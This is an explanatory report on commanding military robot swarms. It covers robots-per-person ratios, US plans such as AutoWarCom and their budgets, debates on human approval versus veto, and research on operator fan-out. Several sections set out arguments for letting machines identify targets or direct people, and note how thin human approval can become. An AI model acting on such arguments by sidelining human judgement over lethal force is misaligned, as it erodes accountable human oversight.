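# Commanding robot swarms at ten and a hundred robots per person: feasibility, command and control

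## What the ratios count and how forces began to plan for them

A military robot swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group. Armed forces have used uncrewed vehicles for decades, but usually with at least one person steering or watching each machine, and often with a larger crew supporting it. Some planners now envision robots outnumbering people by ten to one or even a hundred to one, on land, in the air, at sea and in space. The technical obstacles include enemy jamming of radio links and the need for software to divide the work among the machines. There are also human obstacles, because people can attend to only so much, somebody has to charge the batteries, and somebody has to answer for the use of force.

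Arguments about how far the ratio can rise can go wrong from the start if they don't make clear what the ratio counts.

### Robots, fleets and swarms

A robot here means any uncrewed vehicle, whether a person drives it remotely or it finds its own way. The definition is deliberately broad and includes both a quadcopter that a soldier flies through video goggles and a satellite that holds its own orbit.

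The word does not specify how much the machine does for itself, even with "autonomous" added. A paper from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, recommends that anyone using the term spell out which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. A drone may avoid trees on its own but still wait for a person to choose every target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the term to software. It argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever drone or missile carries out the strike. Such software does not add to the count of robots, but it may change the ratio because it can take over work that would otherwise need people.

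A fleet is many robots under one authority, whether or not they coordinate with each other. A swarm is many robots that coordinate with each other and that a person directs as a group. Two hundred drones with two hundred pilots are a fleet. They become a swarm only when the drones themselves divide up the fields to search and cover the gap when one is shot down, so that a person can direct them all with a single order.

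Manned-unmanned teaming is a more modest arrangement in which a crewed vehicle or a soldier works with one or a few robots under close direction. One example is the US Air Force's planned "collaborative combat aircraft", which are to fly alongside human pilots to gather intelligence, confuse enemy electronics or attack targets. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from teaming to swarms, because one person cannot treat two hundred robots roughly as junior colleagues, as a pilot can with two robot wingmen.

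### Command, control and the veto

Command and control change in different ways as the number of robots per person grows. Command means setting aims, limits and priorities, with the authority to do so. Control means steering, monitoring and correcting what the robots do in pursuit of those aims. An officer who orders a swarm to search a valley, stay west of the river and look for vehicles first is exercising command. Steering one drone around a hill it is about to hit is control. The ratio of robots to people rises mostly by moving control from people to machines. Command stays with a person, and the person who directs a swarm as a group during a mission is the swarm commander.

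How much control a person keeps depends on what the robots may do without approval. Specialists call the arrangement "human in the loop" when the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it, and "human on the loop" when the machine acts unless a person stops it.

The choice between requiring approval and allowing only a veto strongly affects how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose, for illustration, that one person supervises 100 robots and each robot reaches a decision worth checking every ten minutes. That makes 600 decisions an hour, or one every six seconds. If each decision needs approval, robots wait whenever the supervisor falls behind, and everyone can see the queue. If the supervisor has only a veto, the robots proceed without waiting, so a supervisor who falls behind loses the chance to object and no delay reveals it. A veto therefore allows almost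 any nominal ratio, but more decisions go unexamined as the ratio rises.

A force can set different rules for different actions. It could let robots pick their own routes, subject to a veto, and still require approval before any of them fires. A claim that one person "controls" a hundred drones means little unless it specifies what those drones may do without approval.

### Three ways of counting

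The force ratio is the number of robots per person in a whole unit or armed force. The operator ratio is the number of robots one person on duty directs at a time. The support burden is all the people a robot needs, including those who launch it, repair it, load it, plan its missions and analyse what it sends back.

A unit of 100 people and 1,000 robots has a force ratio of 10 to 1. If ten operators are on duty and all the robots are working, its operator ratio is 100 to 1, so either figure could describe the same unit on the same day. Working around the clock takes three shifts, or 30 operators, which leaves 70 people for everything else.

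If each of those 70 people works eight hours a day and does nothing but tend robots (no cooking, guard duty or leave), together they supply 560 hours a day, or about 34 minutes per robot. With ten times as many robots and no more people, each robot would get about 3.4 minutes a day.

| | Unit with 1,000 robots | Unit with 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Force ratio | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
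| Operators on duty | 10 | 10 |
| Operator ratio, all robots working | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Operators across three shifts | 30 | 30 |
| People left for everything else | 70 | 70 |
| Support time per robot per day | about 34 minutes | about 3.4 minutes |

The sum has a general form. Let *s* be the number of shifts, *a* the share of robots working at any moment, *k* the operator ratio, *h* the hours of support work that each robot needs per day, and *w* the hours that each person works per day. The unit then needs

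*s* × *a* / *k* + *h* / *w*

people per robot, and its force ratio cannot exceed one divided by that number.

With three shifts, every robot working, 100 robots per operator, half an hour of support per robot and an eight-hour day, the expression comes to 0.03 + 0.0625, or 0.0925 people per robot. The ceiling is therefore about 11 robots per person. If better software let one operator direct any number of robots, the 0.03 would almost vanish, but the ceiling would rise only to 16. Cutting support from 30 minutes to 15 would raise the ceiling to about the same level without any change to the software.

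Half an hour is an illustrative figure, probably far too high for a throwaway quadcopter and far too low for an uncrewed ship, but the calculation has the same structure whatever figure is used. When most of the robots are working at once, a high force ratio requires a high operator ratio. A high operator ratio is never enough by itself, though, and past a certain point raising it further adds almost nothing to the force ratio.

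Counting robots in storage can make a force ratio look better than it is. If only 100 of the 1,000 robots are deployed at a time, the ten operators have ten each, and the unit can report a force ratio of 10 to 1 without anyone directing more than ten machines. The problem is worse with one-way attack drones, because a force uses them up like ammunition, and the number in storage at the start of a week is a poor guide to how many a unit can launch by the end of it.

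The other habit is to define the unit narrowly. Moving repairs to a depot, or image analysis to a contractor in another country, removes people from the denominator without reducing the work. Measuring the support burden reveals this, which may be why that measure appears in fewer headlines.

### From forecasts to force plans

In January 2014 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, by Robert Work and Shawn Brimley. They expected uncrewed and increasingly autonomous systems to become central to warfare but could not say when, so they left the last two digits of the year in the title open. Work became US deputy secretary of defense a few months later, which gave the idea an early sponsor near the top of the Pentagon.

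In 2018 Mick Ryan, then a major general in the Australian Army, examined the people, training, doctrine and upkeep that a mixed human-machine force would need by 2030. His study, *Human-Machine Teaming for Future Ground Forces*, was written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. In a companion article for Defense One, *How to Plan for the Coming Era of Human-Machine Teaming*, he warned that robots might add to soldiers' mental load, since an infantry soldier could end up responsible for several air and ground vehicles while also fighting as part of a human team. He also thought that humans were becoming the slowest part of military decision-making, and that forces might have to delegate more functions to machines. These two observations are in tension, and much of the later debate is about which deserves more weight. Ryan later returned to the subject with Clint Hinote, a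 retired US Air Force general.

In Ryan's timetable, armies would experiment until about 2023, decide and invest until about 2030, and then make the major choices about the size and shape of the force. American planning in 2026 is somewhat ahead of that schedule.

The most widely repeated forecast came from Mark Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to Axios' *One-third of U.S. military could be robotic, Milley predicts*, he told an audience in July 2024 that robots and other smart machines would make up as much as a third of the US military within 10 to 15 years, and that the number of human troops would probably fall. He leaned "toward humans in the loop" for weapons, but expected the question to stay open for about a decade.

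It is unclear what Milley's third is a third of. If it counts people and robots together, it means one robot for every two people, or a ratio of 0.5 to 1. A force at 10 to 1 would be 91% robots, and one at 100 to 1 would be 99% robots. On that reading, even the 10 to 1 ratio is twenty times higher than a forecast that sounded radical in 2024.

The British government specified proportions of equipment instead. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set out a "20-40-40" mix for the British Army: 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable uncrewed platforms, and 40% consumables, which include shells and missiles as well as one-way drones. Even if every consumable counts as a robot, that is only four robots per crewed platform. With four soldiers in each crewed platform, the ratio falls to one robot per person, and counting mechanics would lower it further.

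Neither forecast describes a force at 10 to 1, let alone 100 to 1. Those ratios are round numbers that stand for two different kinds of control. An operator with ten robots may still be able to follow each one, if only by checking them in turn. With a hundred, this is no longer possible, so the operator has to give orders to groups and depend on the machines to work out the rest.

### American plans in late 2026

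The United States has moved quickly and gone furthest towards building an institution around robots. In January 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, listed AI-powered swarms among seven priority projects (*Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*). That spring it put most of its hopes for drones in the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier push to field cheap drones in large numbers. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, called the group "a pathfinder" that looks for the best technology and works to integrate it.

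A July memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, then gave one manager responsibility for ground robots, underwater robots, swarming software, counter-drone systems and the logistics behind them. Programmes outside that portfolio have to coordinate with the manager on data formats, communications standards and interfaces, which matter because robots must exchange data to form a swarm.

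By then there were several versions of the idea of a separate headquarters. MeriTalk, a trade outlet on government technology, reported in the spring that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had signalled a "sub-unified" command, which would sit under an existing headquarters. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had just launched its own Autonomous Warfare Command to work against cartels and respond to disasters, but that is a regional body, not the national one. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a higher-level command than Hegseth had. Its draft defence bill would create a robot-warfare command under a four-star general, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*.

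On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom. It would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), on a level with the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific. It would also have "service-like authorities", some of the powers to buy equipment and shape a workforce that normally belong to the Army, Navy and Air Force. The target date is 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon would also phase in new military job categories so that people can make a career of operating robots.

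An interim team, Project Agincourt, has the year in between to prepare. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief who led uncrewed systems development for a special operations unit. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in mid-October that each military service would set up a component command. Aviation Week's *Debrief* reported that the Army had announced its own and ordered the creation of autonomous units.

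On 30 November, West and Strasiser set out their deadlines in a one-page memo, which Vincent obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Guidance to the forces, including instructions on career fields for robotics, was due by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's powers are due by the end of the year, and a commander is due to be nominated by 7 January 2027. The target for "initial operational capability", the point at which a new organisation can do some of its job, is now 1 October 2027.

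A new combatant command with powers of this kind needs legislation. If Congress doesn't pass any, West and Strasiser wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That would probably produce an organization with fewer powers than the command Hegseth described, since a secretary can only delegate powers that the department already has. The mission they reported as approved is to build and sustain affordable robots at scale and focus on "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It includes no target for robots per person.

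The sums are large and easy to count twice. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, up from $225.9 million the year before. That is roughly a 240-fold increase for a little-known office.

Nearly all of it is a package called Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) divides the package's $53.6 billion into $39.2 billion for autonomous systems and the factories to make them, and $14.4 billion, more than a quarter of the total, for defence against drones. The same book gives $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the whole department. That figure includes the $39.2 billion, so MeriTalk counts that money twice when it calls the $54 billion "additional". With all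 counter-drone spending included, the request comes to a little under $75 billion, in line with the "over $74B" in the department's briefing slides, *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026).

A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covers operations, maintenance, training and sustainment as well as machines, so the request includes at least part of the support burden.

DAWG and AutoWarCom may not receive the money planned for them. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (Gettinger, 2026), updated on 3 September, splits the DAWG request into $1.0 billion of ordinary annual funding and $53.6 billion that Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House's defence authorization bill, the Senate committee's version and the House spending bill each included the $1.0 billion,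 but none had become law by that date. The Senate committee also wanted to restrict DAWG's funds until the Pentagon submitted reports required by earlier laws. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in late October that AutoWarCom's start-up money was also to come from a reconciliation bill, whose passage was in doubt.

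## Four views of how far the ratio can rise

American plans for military robots set no target for the number of robots per person, and opinions differ on what it should be. Some officers expect one person to direct perhaps a hundred robots at a time. A British engineering company argues that groups of different machines working together will be more useful than large uniform swarms. Two philosophers predict that software will direct people in much of warfare. Humanitarian and disarmament organisations want a limit on armed robots that applies no matter how good the software becomes.

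The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how well a swarm works once its radio links fail, and partly about which decisions should stay with people, a question that trials can't settle.

### One commander, a hundred robots

The case for very high ratios begins with how many people drones need today. Hinote and Ryan point out in *Empowering the Edge* (2024) that a large share of uncrewed systems still need at least one operator each, and often more. They call this arrangement expensive, hard to staff and tactically vulnerable. It is vulnerable partly because both armies in Ukraine can locate a drone team by its radio emissions and quickly fire on it, so each extra team gives the enemy another target.

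Drones, meanwhile, have become cheap enough to lose. Hinote and Ryan cite an estimate from the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 a month in 2023. An army that can replace drones at that rate, but must find a pilot for each one in the air, will probably run short of pilots first. The remedy they propose is software that lets one person direct many machines. The argument goes roughly like this:

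1. Drones are becoming cheap and plentiful enough for front-line leaders to have many of their own.
2. While each drone needs its own operator, the supply of operators limits how many can fight.
3. Commanders already direct people by stating an aim and some limits, and software can turn the same kind of order into tasks for each robot.
4. An order to a group takes about as much effort whether the group has ten robots or a hundred.
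5. One person can therefore direct about a hundred robots, and a force can have far more robots than people.

Hinote and Ryan are the source for most of this view, but not for the figure of a hundred robots per person. They write that the ratio of humans to uncrewed systems will soon "flip" and, more cautiously, that robots may outnumber people within the coming decade. A flip only means that there will be more than one robot per person. The figure of a hundred comes from trials by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which one person directed about that many robots.

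The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is true of orders but not of everything else that reaches a commander. If a commander gives each of five groups a new order every ten minutes, that makes 30 orders an hour whether the groups have two robots each or twenty. But if each robot needs a person's help once every five hours, ten robots will produce two requests an hour and a hundred will produce twenty. Even with software that interprets group orders perfectly, a commander could be overwhelmed if the robots get stuck often enough.

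In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), DAWG and the Navy opened a prize competition for software of this kind, an "orchestrator" that would pass one person's orders to a mixed group of robots. Defense One (2026) interpreted it as a sign that the military was looking beyond bulk buying, after the Replicator programme had missed a key August goal. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, speaking as DAWG's director, told companies that he wanted people to command robots as they command one another. In DIU's announcement he described giving orders in plain language that set out "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", instead of clicking through menus.

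Breaking Defense reported that a service member with no special training should be able to give such orders by text or voice. One sample order in the guidance to companies, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", arranges five vehicles in a diagonal line. Another tells the robots to hold still and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. The second order is harder for a machine because the software has to keep monitoring and work out what counts as a threat. A high ratio requires orders of this second kind, because a commander who has to list vehicles by number is unlikely to get far past five.

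Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the project was under Project Agincourt by November. Agincourt's chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, said the software would cut operators' workload and put the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". The department promised to publish the results when the competition ends. Its announcement did not give a number of robots per operator, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

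Group orders also have to work when a commander loses contact with the units below. Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, proposes that commanders train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and give copies to subordinate units before the fighting starts. A unit that lost its link to headquarters would still have software that reflects what the commander wanted in much more detail than a written order does. Hinote also lists hypotheses about how people and machines might divide the decisions, and expects some of them to be wrong.

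| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| People | Going to war; authorising lethal force and setting its limits; stopping early; recognising that an algorithm is misbehaving |
| People and machines together | Choosing a strategy or tactic; adopting a changed plan |
| Machines, with a human veto | Identifying targets; matching weapons and other effects to targets |
| Machines | Recognising that conditions have changed; suggesting changes to the plan |

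People alone make four of the ten decisions, and identifying targets is not one of them. Hinote thinks a person's most important job will be to notice when the algorithms drift from the commander's intent and correct them while they keep fighting. For instance, an enemy might fool the software with false signals, or the software might miscalculate its chances and use up scarce weapons too fast.

That job is demanding, as Hinote's own account of trust shows. An experienced planner can see at once whether a program has matched tanker aircraft sensibly to the planes that need fuel. People are least able to catch a machine's mistakes in work involving a crowded radio spectrum, which is also where machines would add most. Nobody can assess the spectrum at a glance, so people may be unable to follow the machine's reasoning, or to follow it in time.

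*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, raises a different objection, based on history. It argues that wars for survival between well-matched powers end up requiring large numbers of people, whatever planners expected in peacetime. It also collects earlier forecasts that now look optimistic or vague. In 2014 General Robert Cone of the US Army suggested that robots could replace a quarter of American troops by 2030. Three years later John Bassett, a British intelligence analyst, predicted that the US military would have more combat robots than soldiers by 2025. In 2020 Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, thought a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade.

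A force that is one-quarter robots has one robot for every three people, so two of those three forecasts are well below one robot per person. The essay warns that governments may cut people because of such forecasts before the machines can replace them. The British Army has already shrunk from 109,600 soldiers in 2000 to 76,950.

One operator might still be able to direct a hundred robots, but this weakens the inference that an army could therefore be small. A country might have excellent swarms and still need several hundred thousand people to hold ground.

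### Squads of different machines

Roke's *Squads vs Swarms* (2025) disputes the idea of a mass of small, identical robots. Roke, part of the Chemring Group, develops software for building and managing the "squads" it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in that recommendation.

The company uses "swarm" more narrowly than most people who write about robots, to mean interchangeable vehicles that all follow the same programmed behaviour, like ants. A squad is a team of different vehicles, people and software agents. A squad's robots can still be a swarm in the ordinary sense, so the dispute is mainly about whether the members should be alike.

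Roke's best example is a survey of a nuclear site after a natural disaster. A uniform swarm could spread out and measure radiation, and it would carry on if a few vehicles got stuck. A squad could do that and more. Aircraft would look for damage from a safe distance, wheeled vehicles would map the damaged areas, and hardened ones would enter the most dangerous parts. Specialised machines would collect samples, and where rubble blocked the wheels, robots with legs could take over. From examples like this the company builds a general case:

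1. Most military tasks have parts that call for different abilities.
2. A robot with every ability would be costly and drain its batteries quickly, while identical simple robots would lack some of the abilities altogether.
3. A mixed team can give each job to the machine that suits it, and hold its expensive specialists back until it needs them.
4. A person can work with such a team by setting goals, answering requests for help and overriding its choices. Control over a uniform swarm may come to little more than calling off the mission.
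5. Squads will therefore do more than uniform swarms, and people will find them easier to govern.

The third premise is the most convincing. One vehicle with a satellite link can relay messages for neighbours that have only short-range radios. Another can do the heavy computing so the rest can use cheaper processors, and a ground vehicle could recharge the others.

The evidence for the conclusion is weaker. Roke relies on examples and its own development work, and does not report a trial comparing squads with uniform swarms on the same task. Hinote and Ryan, who have no squad software of their own, offer some support. They also favour mixed groups, in which a few robots carry advanced sensors, most carry simple munitions and some are decoys. But they want this mix within a large mass of cheap machines, so their view supports variety but does not support keeping groups small.

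Variety becomes a disadvantage when mixed teams start to lose members. Roke accepts that uniform swarms are naturally resilient and that designers have to build resilience into squads. How much this matters depends on the rate of loss. If each robot has a 20% chance of being destroyed on a mission, independently of the others, a uniform swarm of 100 will come back with about 80 robots, all able to do the same work. A squad of five different specialists has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of keeping all five.

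With two robots in each role, the squad has ten members and an 82% chance of keeping every role filled. Adding a third robot to each role raises the chance to 96% and the squad's size to fifteen. Small squads make sense at a damaged power station, where the robots are not under fire, but squads in combat need more robots to keep every role filled.

Organizing robots into squads is compatible with a high ratio of robots to people. Roke gives no figure for the size of a squad or the number of squads one person can lead, but it expects squads to combine into larger structures much as military units do. If one person led five squads of fifteen, for example, they would direct 75 robots, which is not far from a hundred. They would be talking to five teams, each able to explain what it can do and ask for help. It is an open question whether that would take less attention than directing one uniform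 swarm, or much more.

### Machines that give the orders

Hinote and Ryan assume that people stay in charge as the number of robots grows, as does Roke. Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who teach philosophy, question that assumption in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023). They respond to Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had used the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as a model for teams of people and machines. Sparrow and Henschke think the minotaur, with its bull's head and human body, will often be a better model.

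Their reasoning turns on which jobs machines do well:

1. Software handles planning, sorting information and choosing among targets better than robots handle physical work, and the software is improving faster.
2. Land and naval forces will go on needing people to load weapons, repair engines, clear buildings and move through mud and rubble.
3. As fighting speeds up, a force that leaves planning and targeting to machines will tend to beat one that waits for people.
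4. People come to defer to a machine that is usually right, so its advice gradually acquires the force of an order.
5. In important parts of warfare, machines will therefore direct people more than people direct machines.

Most of the evidence is civilian. In Amazon's warehouses, software chooses storage locations that make goods quickest to collect, so workers need a handheld device to find each item. Algorithms also choose routes for long-distance truck drivers and monitor how they drive.

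The military examples are more tentative. The US Army has a radar-guided gun for shooting down incoming rockets and shells, and an operator has to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that operators seldom overrule the system, which would make it a minotaur in practice even though a person formally has the final say. They give no figures on how often operators refuse to authorise an engagement.

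Warehouses are also an easier setting than battlefields. The company owns the building, knows where everything is and has no opponent trying to corrupt its stock list. A commander's software would have to cope with decoys and false signals, and the soldier on the spot may have information that the software lacks. Still, the machine's task is fairly simple in some cases. Sparrow and Henschke mention engagements where every enemy tank, submarine or fighter aircraft may be a legitimate target, and where existing software can tell them from civilian objects.

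The force ratio is the same whoever gives the orders, but an operator ratio requires a person to direct the robots. If software decides which robots to launch and which to repair, and sends the tasks to mechanics' phones, the support crew works for the machine much as a warehouse worker does. Sparrow and Henschke describe some autonomous weapons as the head of a minotaur whose body is the crew that loads and maintains them. A force could therefore reach a very high force ratio without anyone learning to command a hundred robots.

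Scharre replied in a podcast for the US Army War College, *AI: Centaurs Versus Minotaurs* (Scharre and Sparrow, 2023), in which the two agreed on more than the title suggests. Scharre conceded that chess, the original inspiration for the centaur, no longer supports his case. For a time the best players were people working with computers, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner only gets in the way. He argued, however, that societies choose how to use a technology, and that people may need to keep some tasks that call for human judgement, even if a machine would perform them better. He also mentioned a "shepherd" model, borrowed from Garry Kasparov, in which the person chooses the right program for each job and leaves it to work.

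Sparrow expected the answer to vary by environment. He thought robots would do all the fighting in space, computers would probably make most command decisions under the sea, and people would keep fighting as infantry for a long time because the ground is so difficult. His example of a job that robots couldn't do in 2023 was emptying a wastepaper basket. Robotics has advanced since then, and his premise that software is much more capable than physical robots is the one most likely to become outdated.

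But closing that gap might not put people back in charge. Sparrow and Henschke warn that software good enough to guide a robot through a ruined street could also make machines better at planning and directing operations.

The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, by William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Blair Wilcox of the Army War College, gives different answers for different levels of command. It expects machine-led teams to spread at the tactical and operational levels because they are faster, and says this may be appropriate. At the strategic level it argues that people should lead, because data alone cannot measure the moral stakes or show how a war should end. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* sees a larger role for people, building on the scholar James Johnson's argument that spreading AI through the armed forces may make human decision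 makers more important. That could hold even if machines made most of the decisions, provided that the decisions left to people set the terms for the rest.

Sparrow and Henschke partly anticipated this. They say that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where one draws its boundary. Software might lead a squad whose human officer answers to a general, who answers to a civilian government. A machine is then in charge of the squad, within a state that people run. This makes the theory easier to accept but harder to test, because almost any force will contain both kinds of team.

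Sparrow and Henschke are also uneasy about their own forecast. Sparrow was a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and the article gives a good deal of space to the objection that a machine cannot respect the people it sends to their deaths. Against this, the article sets fewer deaths from friendly fire, less risk to soldiers and a better chance of winning, and it calls the military case "remarkably strong". In a later podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)* (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke), Henschke said his interest was in whether command by machines would be legitimate.

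### A limit set by human judgement

Many humanitarian and disarmament organisations care most about how much judgement a person exercises before a weapon strikes. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained "meaningful human control" in detail in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, a British disarmament organisation. They asked for predictable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and where it will operate, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and a way to hold people to account.

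The International Committee of the Red Cross set out its own position in May 2021. It concerns autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and strike targets without a person's intervention. The committee asked states to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For the remainder it wanted limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, so that a person could exercise judgement over a specific attack. Neither document sets a maximum number of robots per person, but a limit follows without much effort:

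1. Before an attack, a person should judge whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable, and that person should be answerable for the result.
2. Judging an attack takes information about the target and its surroundings, and it takes time.
3. One person has only so much time and can absorb only so much information.
4. Adding armed robots produces more attacks to judge, unless the robots attack less often or several of them join in the same attack.
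5. The number of armed robots per person therefore has a ceiling, and software that makes the robots more capable does not remove it.

A simple formula shows what sets the ceiling. If each attack needs *m* minutes of judgement, and each armed robot is ready to make *a* attacks per hour, one person can judge the attacks of at most

60 / (*m* × *a*)

robots. With five minutes for each attack and one attack per robot every two hours, the limit is 24 robots. If the person takes only 20 seconds over each attack, the limit becomes 360. In both cases a person has approved every strike. Almost everything depends on how much judgement the approval contains.

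*Strategic Centaurs* reports that Israeli analysts in Gaza spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a probable member of a terrorist group, and often checked only that the target was a man. Lavender produced targets and did not steer robots, so the case is not direct evidence about swarms. But it suggests that a rule requiring human approval will not limit the ratio unless it also ensures people have enough time to make each judgement.

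The formula counts attacks, and one attack can involve many robots. If a commander studies an enemy radar site and sends 50 drones to destroy it, one judgement covers all 50. One judgement would not cover 50 drones sent to search a district and strike whatever each one classifies as a launcher. A limit based on judgement would allow the salvo but weigh strongly against the armed search.

Opponents ask why a person's judgement should matter so much if a machine would do less harm. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) separates two positions that critics sometimes treat as one. The first is that autonomous weapons should be rejected even if they would kill fewer civilians and cause soldiers less needless suffering than human fighters do. The second is that machines will never comply with the laws of war as well as people do. The article finds the first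 position ethically troubling but raises no ethical objection to the second, because the second rests on a prediction.

A limit on the ratio that rests on how machines perform should rise if they improve. Only a limit that rests on principle stays fixed "whatever technology allows", and anyone who defends it has to accept that it might one day lead to more deaths. They can reply that a death for which nobody is answerable is itself a wrong, or that the evidence of better performance will come from the armed forces that want to use the weapons. The second reply is more practical, but it is about evidence, so good enough independent testing would answer it.

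Sparrow and Henschke also challenge people who object to machines giving orders but accept machines that kill. If it is wrong to let a machine tell a soldier what to do, they write, it is hard to see how it could be right to let a machine kill someone.

### Where the views fit together

A single unit with 96 unarmed scouts and 24 armed robots could satisfy most of what each side wants. One commander would direct all the scouts, which would work in mixed teams, some carrying good cameras and others relaying messages. Four people would oversee six armed robots each and approve every attack. Ten mechanics would get their list of repairs from scheduling software.

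The operator ratio is 96 to 1 for scouting and 6 to 1 for attack. The average across the five people who direct robots is 24 to 1, though none of them works at that ratio. The force ratio, which also counts the mechanics, is 8 to 1.

Scouting and attack are not entirely separate tasks, because scouts find the targets. If software on a scout labels a lorry as a missile launcher, the person who approves the strike may have only that label and a blurred picture to judge by. The low ratio for attack protects human judgement only if the approver can check what the scouts report, and a hundred scouts will produce many reports to check.

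Other conflicts remain even in a well-designed unit. Hinote would let machines identify targets subject only to a veto, which people who want a judgement before every attack cannot accept at any ratio. Advocates of cheap mass also want to send more armed robots than an enemy can shoot down, and want them to keep fighting after the enemy jams their links. A robot that has lost its link cannot receive new approval, so it has to hold fire or act on earlier permission, which becomes less reliable as the situation changes.

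### Six questions that divide them

Six questions account for most of what is left of the disagreement.

- How many robots can one person attend to? The case for a hundred needs robots that rarely ask for help. The case for a limit on armed robots needs enough attention left over to examine each attack.
- How much can the robots sort out among themselves? Group orders save effort only if the machines can divide the work and adjust when some of them fail. Mixed squads ask more of this software than uniform swarms do.
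- What happens when jamming or distance cuts the links? Hinote's answer is to put the commander's intent into software before the fight. It is a much better answer for a robot that takes pictures than for one that carries explosives.
- Can one person direct robots on land, in the air, at sea and in space together? The Pentagon wants a single operator for a mixed fleet. Sparrow expects machines to take over at very different speeds in different places, which would make a single ratio for a whole force close to meaningless.
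- How much human work lies behind each robot? The support burden limits the force ratio however good the command software is, and the people who carry it may be the ones taking orders from machines.
- Who is responsible when a robot kills the wrong person? Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to settle on someone further up the chain of command. Whether that is fair depends on what the person knew, and on whether there was still time to stop the attack.

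## How many robots one person can attend to

Whether one person can direct a hundred robots depends largely on how often each robot needs attention and for how long. Researchers have studied this since the early 2000s, mostly by having volunteers operate simulated robots. Much of the work builds on a short formula.

### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich drew a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls from the moment its operator turns away. Neglect time ends where the curve crosses the lowest level the operator will accept.

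Suppose a person attends to identical robots in turn. Each robot takes up one interaction time and then runs by itself for one neglect time, so it needs the person again after the two combined. Fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep at acceptable performance, is the number of interaction times that fit into that cycle:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a robot can run alone for 90 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 10 seconds of interaction, the cycle lasts 100 seconds and the fan-out is 10. To reach a fan-out of 100 with the same interaction time, each robot would have to run alone for 990 seconds, or 16.5 minutes. If the neglect time stays at 90 seconds, each interaction can last only about 0.9 seconds.

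A person can't diagnose a stuck vehicle in 0.9 seconds, but can give a ten-second order to ten robots at once, which takes one second per robot. One person could command a hundred robots in ten such groups if each group needed a new order only every 100 seconds. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a swarm system from the defence company Northrop Grumman that relies on spreading the operator's time across robots in this way.

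### What the early studies measured

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with races through a simulated maze. Eight people competed for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers had often collected their pay without trying very hard. Each player had 18 robots and had to find ten targets in a maze whose parts stayed hidden until a robot reached them. Players dragged a marker to show each robot where to go. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots making progress at once.

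| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight and stops at an obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles and carries on | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around obstacles it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

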